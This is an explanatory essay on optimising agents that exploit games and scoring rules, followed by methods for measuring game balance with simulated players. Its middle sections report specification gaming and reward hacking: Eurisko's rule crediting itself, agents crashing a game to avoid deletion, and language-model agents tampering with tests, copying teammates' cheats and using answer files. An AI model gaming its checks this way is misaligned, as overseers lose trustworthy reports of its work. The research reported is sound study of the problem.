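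In *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, a thread started by doomhunk, one player remembers the fleet as having agile ships in 1981 and heavily armoured ones in 1982. Lenat's paper and the published 1981 list both contradict this, so the player has almost certainly swapped the two years.

Another popular story is that Lenat destroyed his own damaged ships because the slowest one held back the agility of the whole fleet. His paper does not mention this. The tactic would have made sense under Housman's draft, which let players abandon damaged ships. According to a reviewer's note in the draft, only ships still in the fighting or waiting close behind would count towards fleet agility. The story is plausible but needs better evidence. The 1982 fleet list might show whether it is true, but a hobbyist looked for the list without success (*Note to Self*, 2025).

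According to some accounts, the organisers banned Lenat. Lenat himself said they asked him not to return and told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again. He agreed to stay away.

### How much of the win belonged to Eurisko

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the unusual designs and recognised the value of most of them, while he recognised the value of the rest and removed mistakes that would have wasted a lot of time. The split is his own estimate, and he reports no run without his daily selections and no comparison with a person using an ordinary battle simulator.

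A later online discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suggests that the win reveals more about the game than about Eurisko. If the fleets decide the result, anyone who simulates enough battles might find a winner. One participant thought that giving the program even 40 percent of the credit was probably too generous, since Lenat was trying to promote it. Lenat was right that there were far too many possible fleets to search systematically or at random, but a simple program can keep its best fleet so far and try small changes to it.

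Experienced players disagree about how well this would work. In a later part of the *CT Only* thread, one player who had written a battle simulator says it quickly shows which changes help. Another replies that the hard part is programming how to choose which ships to send forward and which enemies to target.

A fair test is now easier to run. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts that White_Flame found the program's code in a public archive of Stanford files in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another programmer, seveno4, explains in *EURISKO* how to run it on a current version of its original programming system. Neither source reports that the program has reproduced the winning fleet. The most useful experiment would give the 1981 rules to both Eurisko and a basic evolutionary search, with no human selection, and compare the results.

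Good evidence suggests that people could find much of the 1981 design unaided. The runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet. Housman wrote that "Rocks" had won the year's tournaments and described the single-battery trick as a general practice among designers. The games of 400 or more turns were also between other players, since most of Lenat's tournament battles lasted a few minutes.

*Note to Self* differs from Housman's account of the other winners. It lists three tournaments in 1981, one of which Lenat won, and calls the other two winning fleets conventional. Housman's account deserves more weight because he wrote at the time and knew the tournaments at first hand, although he may have been thinking mainly of Lenat's win. *Note to Self* also says there was no national play-off, which makes Lenat's description of Eurisko as the top-ranked player in the United States hard to justify.

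Eurisko's clearest contribution was therefore the small ship that could not be hit, along with the ship built to destroy it. Lenat was a little disappointed that no other entrant had anything like the small ship.

### The rule that credited itself

Eurisko could also write rules about how to search, and it gave those rules worth scores too. One of the first, which Lenat calls H59, soon had a score of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat could not see why at first. He watched it run and found that whenever Eurisko produced a highly rated new idea, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The scoring system then rewarded H59 for ideas it had contributed nothing to.

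H59 exploited Lenat's scoring system by raising the score meant to measure useful discoveries without making any. This was an early example of what researchers now call specification gaming. The fleets had also exploited rules, in their case the tournament's, but Lenat was fine with that because he wanted to win.

It was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change nearly all of its code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the program where the rules could not modify it. Another faulty rule, which called for deleting every rule that the program had written, needed no such repair because Eurisko happened to delete that rule among the first.

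### Evolved players in Rise of Atlantis

Lenat wanted to win someone else's game. In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) used a similar kind of search to improve a game they were developing, *Rise of Atlantis*. It is a turn-based strategy game in which players gather resources, hire troops and fight. They wanted to know whether simulated players could find flaws before human players did.

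The team built three kinds of player so that the results would depend less on one programmer's habits. In the first, each unit acted separately on simple drives such as hunger, fear and curiosity. In the second, advisers for matters such as war and building competed for resources. The third looked for familiar situations, such as an enemy at the border, and chose a response. All three received only the information a human player would have.

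A genetic algorithm then adjusted each kind of player. It started with 128 random versions, matched them in pairs and deleted the losers until 32 remained. It combined and slightly altered the survivors to make new versions, and repeated the process for about 24 hours. After 20 generations, the players were clearly better than the random ones.

One of them found a way to profit endlessly from grain. It hired as many troops as possible, set them all to harvesting, fed them some of the grain and sold the rest to pay for more troops. The price should have collapsed as the villages filled with grain they could not use, but the game did not let any price fall below one gold piece. Grain normally sold for two, so the surplus still brought in half the usual price. When the team changed this minimum, the strategy disappeared.

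Other players hired more troops early than they could afford to keep. The team left this strategy in the game because players didn't need it to win and it looked fun. The search could show that a strategy worked, but people still had to decide whether it was a problem and choose a fix. Later researchers have tried to automate that step.

The players also showed which options were not worth using. Most of them stopped producing iron goods after the team raised the cost of making iron. They had made these goods before, so they probably stopped because of the higher cost, not a lack of ability. They also stopped using horses once training them required a stable. Games lasted about 300 turns on average, so a person taking two minutes a turn would need ten hours to finish one, which the team considered too long.

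The most surprising finds were faults in the program. The genetic algorithm deleted players that lost, so a player that crashed the game could avoid deletion. Several versions evolved ways to do this. One of them worked as follows:

1. The player starved a hero until it was almost dead, which made it very bad at every task, including recruitment.
2. The hero hired a troop, and the program calculated its size as zero people.
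3. The troop lost a person, which took its size to minus one.
4. The program removed troops whose size reached zero, but this one had skipped past zero and stayed in the game.

The resulting "zombie" troop could not die and produced food and gold every turn, presumably because the upkeep for minus one person was negative. It also crashed the game when it entered battle. Few human testers would starve their own hero and then send it out to recruit.

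Salge and colleagues report that human play tests before the evolution had revealed none of the winning strategies. They suggest that people avoid dull, repetitive play and try to use all of a game's features. This explanation is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence that programs are better testers, because the team describes the human tests as superficial and does not say how many people took part or for how long. They also say that people found the revised game more fun, but give no figures.

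The comparison between the three kinds of player has a similar weakness. The simplest kind was the best at finding both strategies and bugs, but it also ran faster and so went through more generations in the same time. The result might have been different if all three had played the same number of games. The two more complex kinds were also harder to maintain, and their student programmers struggled to keep them working each time the rules changed.

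## Why optimising agents find strategies nobody intended

Eurisko's self-crediting rule and the *Rise of Atlantis* players that crashed the game both did well by a measure without doing what its authors wanted. Neither program had to understand those wishes or work against them. An ordinary search for high scores can produce specification gaming in these steps:

1. A designer wants a certain behaviour, such as good racing, and chooses a score that rises with it in every case the designer has thought of.
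2. The agent tries many behaviours, at first more or less at random.
3. Training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent, whatever the designer would think of them.
4. The agent tries variations on these. The longer this goes on, the more likely it is that some variation falls outside the cases the designer thought of.
5. If that variation scores higher than the intended behaviour, training favours it.

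### A race that pays less than going in circles

Suppose a boat race lasts at most five minutes. Finishing the course takes two minutes, earns 100 points and ends the game. A lagoon near the start has three targets. Each is worth 5 points and reappears ten seconds after a boat hits it, so a boat that circles the lagoon every ten seconds earns 90 points a minute.

| Strategy | Original rules | Prize for finishing raised to 200 | Targets never reappear |
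|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Circle for five minutes | 450 | 450 | 15 |
| Circle for three minutes, then finish | 370 | 470 | 115 |

Under the original rules, a boat that circles for more than 67 seconds scores more than one that finishes. Raising the prize for finishing never makes it best to go straight there, because a boat with time to spare can always collect the lagoon's points first. With a prize of 200 points, for example, the best strategy is to circle for three minutes and then go to the finish. Stopping the targets from reappearing works much better, since the lagoon is then worth only 15 points.

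Designers put points along the route because a beginner that steers at random may never reach the finish, and would then learn nothing from a reward given only there. Researchers call these points shaping rewards. DeepMind (2020) warns that they can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward assigns a value to every position and gives the agent the change in value when it moves. A boat might gain a point for each metre of progress and lose one for each metre back. A lap of the lagoon would then earn no points overall, because the boat ends where it began.

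### Three cases from games

The invented race simplifies a real case. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced. But *CoastRunners* gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

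The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

DeepMind describes the points as a shaping reward given to the agent, which could suggest that researchers added them, but OpenAI says they were part of the game. People who play to win the race have little reason to stay in the lagoon, so the scoring caused no obvious problem until OpenAI trained an agent to maximise it. The flaw was in the choice of reward, although the points available in the lagoon would be a flaw in the rules if a tournament ranked players by score.

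In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games with a simple evolutionary method. It makes 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, lets each copy play one game, and blends the 50 highest scorers into the next network. It selects those 50 by game score alone.

One of the games was *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. In one of the two exploits the method found, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could do this over and over. This looks like a flaw in the rules, because the reward for killing the enemy cancelled the penalty for dying.

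The other exploit used a bug in the game. The agent completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The game failed to move on to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. The researchers did not know why. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* reports that players have since reproduced the glitch, which involves stepping on certain blocks before the level changes.

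Hide-and-seek is the most elaborate of the three cases. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes teams of hiders and seekers trained through self-play in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. After a preparation period, the hiders earned +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for touching a box or a ramp.

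After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to jump in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

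The seekers could ride boxes because the program let agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they were not on the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it therefore moved the box along with itself. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built a shelter.

Other exploits depended on errors in the simulated physics. Packt Hub lists two that involved ramps. Hiders found a way to remove the ramps from the play area, and seekers found that they could launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders also sometimes took a box and kept running away, which required no physics error. The reward gave them no reason to stay nearby, so the team added a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

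### From millions of games to a few attempts

The hide-and-seek agents started with no knowledge of boxes or ramps. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to the game with a pretrained agent that can reason about what happened and revise its approach. This agent quickly found similar uses of tools, without the long period of trial and error. The two speeds can't be compared fairly, because the new version has only one hider and one seeker and differs in other ways, but the result does show that prior knowledge can replace a lot of search.

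The same is probably true of cheating. A language-model agent is a language model with tools for tasks such as reading files and running code. It may already know common ways to fool a test, and it can look at how a task is set up before it acts. Papers about these agents usually use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this with programming problems in which one test requires a wrong answer, so a model can pass every test only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more.

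*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used these problems to study how cheating spreads between agents. Its 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents. Every agent had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could therefore either submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the problem.

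When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone but received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

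The sentence led many agents to cheat just by revealing what the automatic check would reward. It gave them no new way to cheat, and cheating was still banned.

Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated as well, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some of this gap could come from the problems, since one that tempts one agent may well tempt its teammates. Later experiments dealt with this by planting cheats in the record and varying how many there were. The percentage of agents who cheated still rose sharply:

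| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the record also gives agents a working method, so they don't have to search for one. This would explain why rejecting a cheat did not stop others from using it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

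Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each network and did not mark any work as accepted. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents still cheated when the record did not show the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent when it already did.

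The study also found evidence against this. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat did cheat more often on a new problem (70 percent compared with 32 percent), but the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

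The study is strong evidence that examples and approval can change an agent's behaviour without further training. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. About 80 percent of the agents also ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Less artificial settings provide some support. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of research agents in which cheating spread through a shared library of accepted work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in one evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by learning how they were scored.

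### Missed exploits and welcome surprises

An optimising agent can miss an exploit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on *Q\*bert* with their own method and another evolutionary method, using three long runs for each. Only one of the six agents had an average score high enough to include the million-point glitch. Even that agent missed it in 22 of 30 test games, although its network was the same each time and the games differed only in a short random delay at the start. Hardly any of its games therefore scored close to its average of about 263,000 points.

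In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the method that found this obscure glitch usually failed to learn something as basic as surfacing for oxygen. In most runs, the agent dived to the bottom and fired left and right until its oxygen ran out. This scored far higher than random play, and small changes to the network rarely led to anything better, a situation researchers call a local optimum. Agents trained as playtesters can miss good strategies for the same reason.

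The amount of training data also matters. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues normally used 64,000 short pieces of play for each update to the agents. When they cut this to 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never learned to lock away the ramps, let alone ride boxes. A designer who tried only these smaller amounts could easily have concluded that the environment had no such flaw.

The famous cases also give little idea of how common these failures are, because people choose them for being surprising. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, keeps a well-known collection of examples. Kotaku reports that Krakovna includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". In one example, a program playing *Tetris* for points paused the game just before it would have lost. The collection shows how varied the failures are, but it leaves out agents that played as intended, so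 it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Designers welcome some unintended strategies. The hide-and-seek reward did not include building shelters or riding boxes, yet OpenAI presented the shelters as a success. Baker and colleagues count box riding among the six stages of strategy that show what competition can teach, but later list it among the flaws that future environments should avoid. The agents learned to build shelters and ride boxes by the same process, so only the designers' aims determine whether a behaviour counts as a discovery or an exploit.

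The best agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained to play the brick-breaking game *Breakout* used a strategy that few designers would want to remove. It opened a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through, which scored many points very quickly.

### How often agents take a shortcut

A better way to estimate how often agents exploit games is to plant a known exploit and count how many agents use it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), using 21 text games, including *Wordle*, *Sudoku* and *Battleship*. They gave 12 language models access to files stored with each game. Some files contained the answer or the opponent's private instructions, and others contained the game's code with a planted bug. In one puzzle, the bug let the player put a larger disc on top of a smaller one.

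The models played each game in series of three and, on average, used at least one exploit in 17.2 percent of series. The rate was 34.8 percent for bugs in the game's code and 12.7 percent for files that contained the answer. Most models used exploits more often as the games got harder. In a longer series of *Wordle* games, the models often played several games before first using the answer file, and then nearly always used it again.

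The figure for bugs is the most relevant to game testing, but the agents could read the faulty code, which gave them a large advantage over players, who usually have to find a bug by playing. The agents' instructions also did not forbid opening other files, so some of what the researchers counted as cheating may have been exploration.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate. The researchers asked seven agents to write programs that predict values in a table of data, and scored the programs on a public test. In two of the three tasks, a program could make useful predictions without a shortcut, but would score much higher on the public test if it looked up closely related examples. The researchers then ran each program on held-out data where the shortcut no longer worked.

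Two language models judged the results and classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. In the two tasks with a useful shortcut, the rates were 82.5 and 72.5 percent. The rate was 16.3 percent in the third task, where the labels were random and an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to predict. Low rates can also be misleading. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8 percent, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8 percent.

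*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with realistic shortcuts and found that they cheated in between 0 and 13.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its basic design and early training, cheated in only 0.6 percent of cases. This fits the idea that training for reward encourages exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

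METR (2026) reports that at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The percentage excludes failed runs, so it could be high even if agents rarely cheat, as long as they also rarely succeed honestly.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, advises against combining such figures into one rate. The studies differ in how visible the shortcut is, whether honest work can succeed and what counts as cheating. The models also rank differently across studies. Claude models had the lowest rates in the experiments by Vaid and Thaman, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest in the one by Prasad and colleagues, at 76.1 percent. These were different versions of Claude, but the contrast is still a good reason not to assume that a model that behaves well in one test will do so in another.

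The studies agree more about remedies. Telling agents not to cheat helps somewhat at best. In the study by Prasad and colleagues, a warning against shortcuts lowered the rate from 60.2 to 54.0 percent, and Roth and colleagues still saw some exploits when they explicitly forbade them. Thaman instead closed the loopholes, for example by removing files the agent did not need to see. This cut the rate by 87.7 percent, from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent of cases, and the agents completed just as many tasks.

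## Measuring imbalance with simulated players

A unit that is slightly too strong is harder to notice than a loophole, because it breaks no rule and any single match with it looks normal. The imbalance becomes clear only over many matches, which simulated players can easily provide.

### Building a table of win rates

Testers can build a table of win rates from simulated matches in four steps:

1. They list the options to compare, such as units or decks, and keep the rest of the game fixed.
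2. They give both sides the same program, so that neither is more skilled.
3. They have every pair of options play many matches. If moving first is an advantage, each option moves first in half of them.
4. They record the share of matches each option won, counting a tie as half a win.

In an invented game, both players secretly choose one of four units, which then fight. Spears beat horses, horses beat bows and bows beat spears, each in 60 percent of matches. Towers beat each of the other three in 55 percent of matches.

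| Win rate (%) | against spear | against horse | against bow | against tower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear | 50 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 48.75 |
| Horse | 40 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 48.75 |
| Bow | 60 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 48.75 |
| Tower | 55 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 53.75 |

Suppose the studio investigates any unit whose average falls outside a band from 45 to 55 percent. All four units pass, including the tower at 53.75 percent. (This average includes matches between two towers.)

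But players who want to win would soon use only towers. Every other unit wins 45 percent of its matches against a tower, so a player who brings a tower with probability t wins 45 + 5t percent of matches against an opponent who always brings one. That is less than half unless t is 1. Since both players have the same options, an equilibrium strategy must win at least half its matches against every unit. The only equilibrium strategy is therefore to always bring a tower.

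Now suppose the designer weakens the tower until it wins 48 percent of its matches against each of the other units. Its average drops to 48.5 percent, still inside the band. An even mix of spears, horses and bows now wins 52 percent of its matches against towers and half of its other matches, so the equilibrium no longer includes the tower, which was the only unit worth using before its average fell by about five points.

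The average misleads because it gives every opponent equal weight, even those nobody would choose. It also changes when the designer adds a duplicate. Adding a second spear that differs only in its artwork raises the bow's average from 48.75 to 51 percent and lowers the horse's to 47, although no matchup has changed. Ratings based on tournament results have the same weakness. As *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) points out, an agent that always plays rock will earn a high rating if enough scissors players join.

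Two options can even have the same average when one is essential and the other is useless. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (Maimon, 2025) discusses a French version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Rock and scissors each beat one option and lose to two, so both average 37.5 percent. But nobody should play rock, because the well does just as well against scissors and paper and also beats rock. Scissors is necessary because nothing else beats paper.

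Maimon calls a game playable if it has an equilibrium in which players use every option. The version with the well is not playable, and Maimon proves that the same is true of any such game with an even number of options, provided that one side is certain to win whenever the players choose differently. Under that condition, adding a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors makes at least one option useless, whatever the new option beats. Games like the one with the tower don't meet the condition, so the proof does not cover them. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games II* (2025) extends the analysis to more than two players.

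### Banning an option to measure its importance

Usage counts can mislead as well. In Jaffe's chess example, players move their knights far more often than their kings, although being able to move the king is essential to the game. A simulated player may also favour one of several equally good strategies by accident, in which case its habits reveal little about the rules.

Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, proposed measuring an option's importance by banning one player from using it. In this method, called restricted play, the two players are equally capable, and the opponent knows about the ban and does its best to exploit it. If the restricted player would otherwise win half its matches, the option's importance is measured by how far that player's win rate falls below 50 percent.

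In the game with four units, a player who may not use towers should mix the other three evenly. The opponent's best reply is to bring a tower every time, and the restricted player then wins 45 percent of games. A player who may not use spears can still win 50 percent by always bringing towers, and the same is true of horses and bows. Restricted play therefore shows that the tower is the only unit whose loss lowers a player's win rate.

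It also measures how much the tower matters. If towers won 50.5 percent of matches against each of the other units, everyone using them would still be the only equilibrium. But banning a player from using them would lower that player's win rate by only half a percentage point, which few players would notice.

The method can miss an imbalance when two options can replace each other. If the game had two identical towers, banning either would not hurt the restricted player, who would use the other. The tester has to ban both together to detect the imbalance, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of options.

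Jaffe and colleagues tried restricted play on *Monsters Divided*, a card game they were developing to teach fractions. Each player has a red monster worth 1, a green one worth 1/2 and a blue one worth 1/6. Both players choose a monster at the same time, and the colours determine whether the highest fraction wins, the lowest, or the one closest to 1/2. Players can then use a power card to change either fraction. The team wanted power cards that kept all three monsters about equally useful.

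The game was small enough for their program to calculate perfect play. The table shows how often a player won after losing access to one monster:

| Power card | Green banned | Blue banned | Red banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1/2 | 13.54% | 7.44% | 7.83% |
| Add 2/3 | 12.38% | 6.76% | 11.62% |
| Add 2 | 10.78% | 10.77% | 10.83% |

A higher figure means the player needed the monster less. With the first card, green was too weak, because red's rule applies when red meets green. Under that rule the highest fraction wins, and adding 1/2 to green only brings it level with red. With the second card, blue was too strong. The third card made the monsters almost equally important.

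The same program tested other restrictions. With a card that multiplied a fraction by 2/3, a player who could not use it on their own monster still won 47.41 percent of games, so that use of the card was nearly worthless. In another version, a player who looked only one move ahead won just 3.41 percent of games, which the team thought too harsh for schoolchildren. After about twenty versions, they chose a pair of power cards to try with people.

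Jaffe estimates that this saved up to twenty rounds of manual evaluation. That estimate is probably too high, since a designer could have found some of the flaws, such as green's inability to beat red, with a little arithmetic. The bigger limitation is that the program played perfectly, and Jaffe acknowledges that a ban may hurt a perfect player much more or much less than a real one.

Most commercial games are too large to solve exactly, so Jaffe suggests using Monte Carlo tree search for them. It estimates how good a move is by simulating many games from that point to the end. It can work without strategic advice about the game, and the tester can ban an action by deleting it from the list of legal moves. The results depend on how well the program plays. A weak program may fail to find a replacement for the banned option, which makes the option look more important than it is.

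### Circular relations and equilibrium weights

The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player a single rating and predicts results from the difference between ratings. It cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rock, paper and scissors, for example, all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between any two of them.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examined a real cycle of wins among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70 percent of games. The second version beat an older program, Zen, essentially every time, but Zen beat the first version in 60 percent of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of these three matchups.

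Their alternative, Nash averaging, treats the table of results as a game. It finds an equilibrium mix of options and rates each option by how well it does against that mix. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads weight most evenly across the options. In the game with four units, the equilibrium mix is all towers, so the tower scores 50 percent and everything else scores 45 percent. Adding a second spear doesn't change these ratings.

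Equilibrium weights can jump after a tiny change in the table, as the tower's weight does when its win rate against the others crosses 50 percent. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this but prove that the results change smoothly. A player who keeps bringing towers after their win rate falls to 48 percent loses at most two percentage points. Before reacting to a change in the weights, a designer should therefore check how much win rate players lose by ignoring the equilibrium.

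An option can also have a large weight without being indispensable. Jaffe computed an equilibrium for 39 characters in a version of *Street Fighter 4*, using a fan site's estimates of win rates. The boxer Balrog had by far the largest weight, 32.7 percent, but a player who never chose him could win 49.4 percent of matches with a suitable mix of other characters. Balrog mattered much less than the tower, whose absence lowers the win rate by five points.

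*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. The tower example has a similar problem. The ratings of the other three units depend only on how they do against towers, so a designer who looked only at the ratings would miss that those three units beat each other in a circle.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, use a method that keeps this information. They find the equilibrium, set aside every option in it, and repeat this with the remaining options until none are left. In the tower game, the first group contains only the tower and the second contains the other three units. Earlier groups are stronger, and a large group indicates many circular relations.

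They applied this to nine real games. For most of these, they created about 1,000 agents by varying how far ahead a search program looked and adding some agents that tried to lose. The groups were small among the strongest and weakest agents and largest in the middle, which gives the shape of a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

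In balance testing, mediocre agents may therefore produce a circle of counters that looks healthy but disappears when people learn to play well. The evidence is limited because Czarnecki and colleagues could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible strategies and used very small versions of some games, such as Go on a 3×3 board. Some circles also remained among their best agents.

Pooling data from different kinds of player can also create a circle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that a group's preferences can run in a circle even when each member's are consistent, and uses equilibrium weights to handle this. Suppose one person ranks three agents A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A designer who finds a circle in pooled match data should therefore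 check whether it also appears among players of similar skill.

### Finding counters when there are too many teams

A full table soon becomes impossible in team games. In *League of Legends*, players can form about 360 million different teams of five from 136 characters. In *Identifying and Clustering Counter Relationships of Team Compositions in PvP Games*, Lin, Shih and colleagues (2024) tried to replace the table with something much smaller. They used records of human matches, but the method would work the same way on simulated ones.

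First, a neural network learns one strength rating for each team, deck or other option. A second network then sorts the options into a limited number of categories and learns how to correct the ratings' predictions for each pair of categories. For example, it might learn that one type of deck does ten points better against another type than their ratings predict.

The researchers tested how often each model could tell which of two options was stronger, using matches it had not trained on:

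| Accuracy (%) | Rating only | Up to 9 categories | Up to 81 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 51.1 | 100 | 100 |
| *Age of Empires II* | 64.5 | 67.7 | 75.4 |
| *Hearthstone* | 81.2 | 85.2 | 94.8 |
| *League of Legends* | 51.1 | 50.9 | 51.0 |

The categories clearly help in the two games with few options. But in *Age of Empires II*, which has 45 civilisations, a model allowed 81 categories put each civilisation in its own, so the resulting table was as large as the one it was supposed to replace. In *League of Legends*, nearly every team in the data was different, and the model was barely more accurate than chance on new matches.

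In *Hearthstone*, the deck with the highest rating, Treant Druid, seemed to dominate all the others when the model had three categories. With nine categories, the model identified a deck called Aggro Paladin as a counter to it. Ratings alone would have given Treant Druid about a 56 percent chance of winning that matchup.

Lin and colleagues also propose two measures of balance. The first counts the options within a chosen tolerance of the strongest. With a tolerance of four percentage points, 25 of the 45 *Age of Empires II* civilisations qualified, but only 3 of 58 *Hearthstone* decks did. In the tower game, only the tower qualifies at four points, but all four units qualify at five. Designers therefore need to decide how large a disadvantage players will accept.

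The second measure counts options that no other option dominates, taking counters into account. By this measure, all 45 civilisations were worth having, and Lin and colleagues concluded that the game was balanced for players willing to learn its many counters. The measure is too lenient, because an option passes if, compared with each rival, it does better against at least one opponent, even an opponent nobody would choose. The four units in the tower game would all pass. For example, towers win 55 percent of matches against horses, but spears win 60 percent, so the tower does not strictly dominate the spear. A game can therefore pass even if everyone should bring the same unit.

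*Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (Lin and Wu, 2025) presents a version that learns after every match. It updates the two ratings as Elo does, then uses the difference between the predicted and actual results to adjust the categories and corrections. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the neural networks, and it could follow a live game without retraining from scratch. However, it rates single options such as decks and does not solve the problem of rating millions of possible teams.

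### How many matches are enough

A win rate from a limited number of matches is partly luck. Near an even split, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of matches. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many matches. The last column below shows how often a tower that really wins 48 percent of its matches against spears would appear to win more than half:

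| Matches | Margin (percentage points) | Chance of a misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | 31% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | less than 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 | practically none |

A hundred matches are enough to find a unit that wins 70 percent of the time, but not to decide whether the tower belongs in the equilibrium. Large tables also produce false alarms. With 45 options there are 990 pairs, and if every pair were perfectly balanced, about 50 would still fall outside the margin by luck. Testers can run more matches for just the suspicious pairs, because giving all 990 pairs 10,000 matches each would take almost 10 million matches, or about 115 days on one processor at a second per match.

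Errors in individual matchups also affect the equilibrium. In the Pokémon study by Ramos and Soria, the margin of error was 1.8 percentage points for a matchup with 2,845 games but about 9 points for those with around 100. Three decks appeared in more than 96 percent of the equilibria calculated from redrawn matchup tables, but the weight of one, Grimmsnarl, had a 95 percent range of 0 to 48.4 percent.

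These margins cover only luck. If the program plays towers badly, a million matches will give a very precise measurement of its bad play.

### What a win-rate table leaves out

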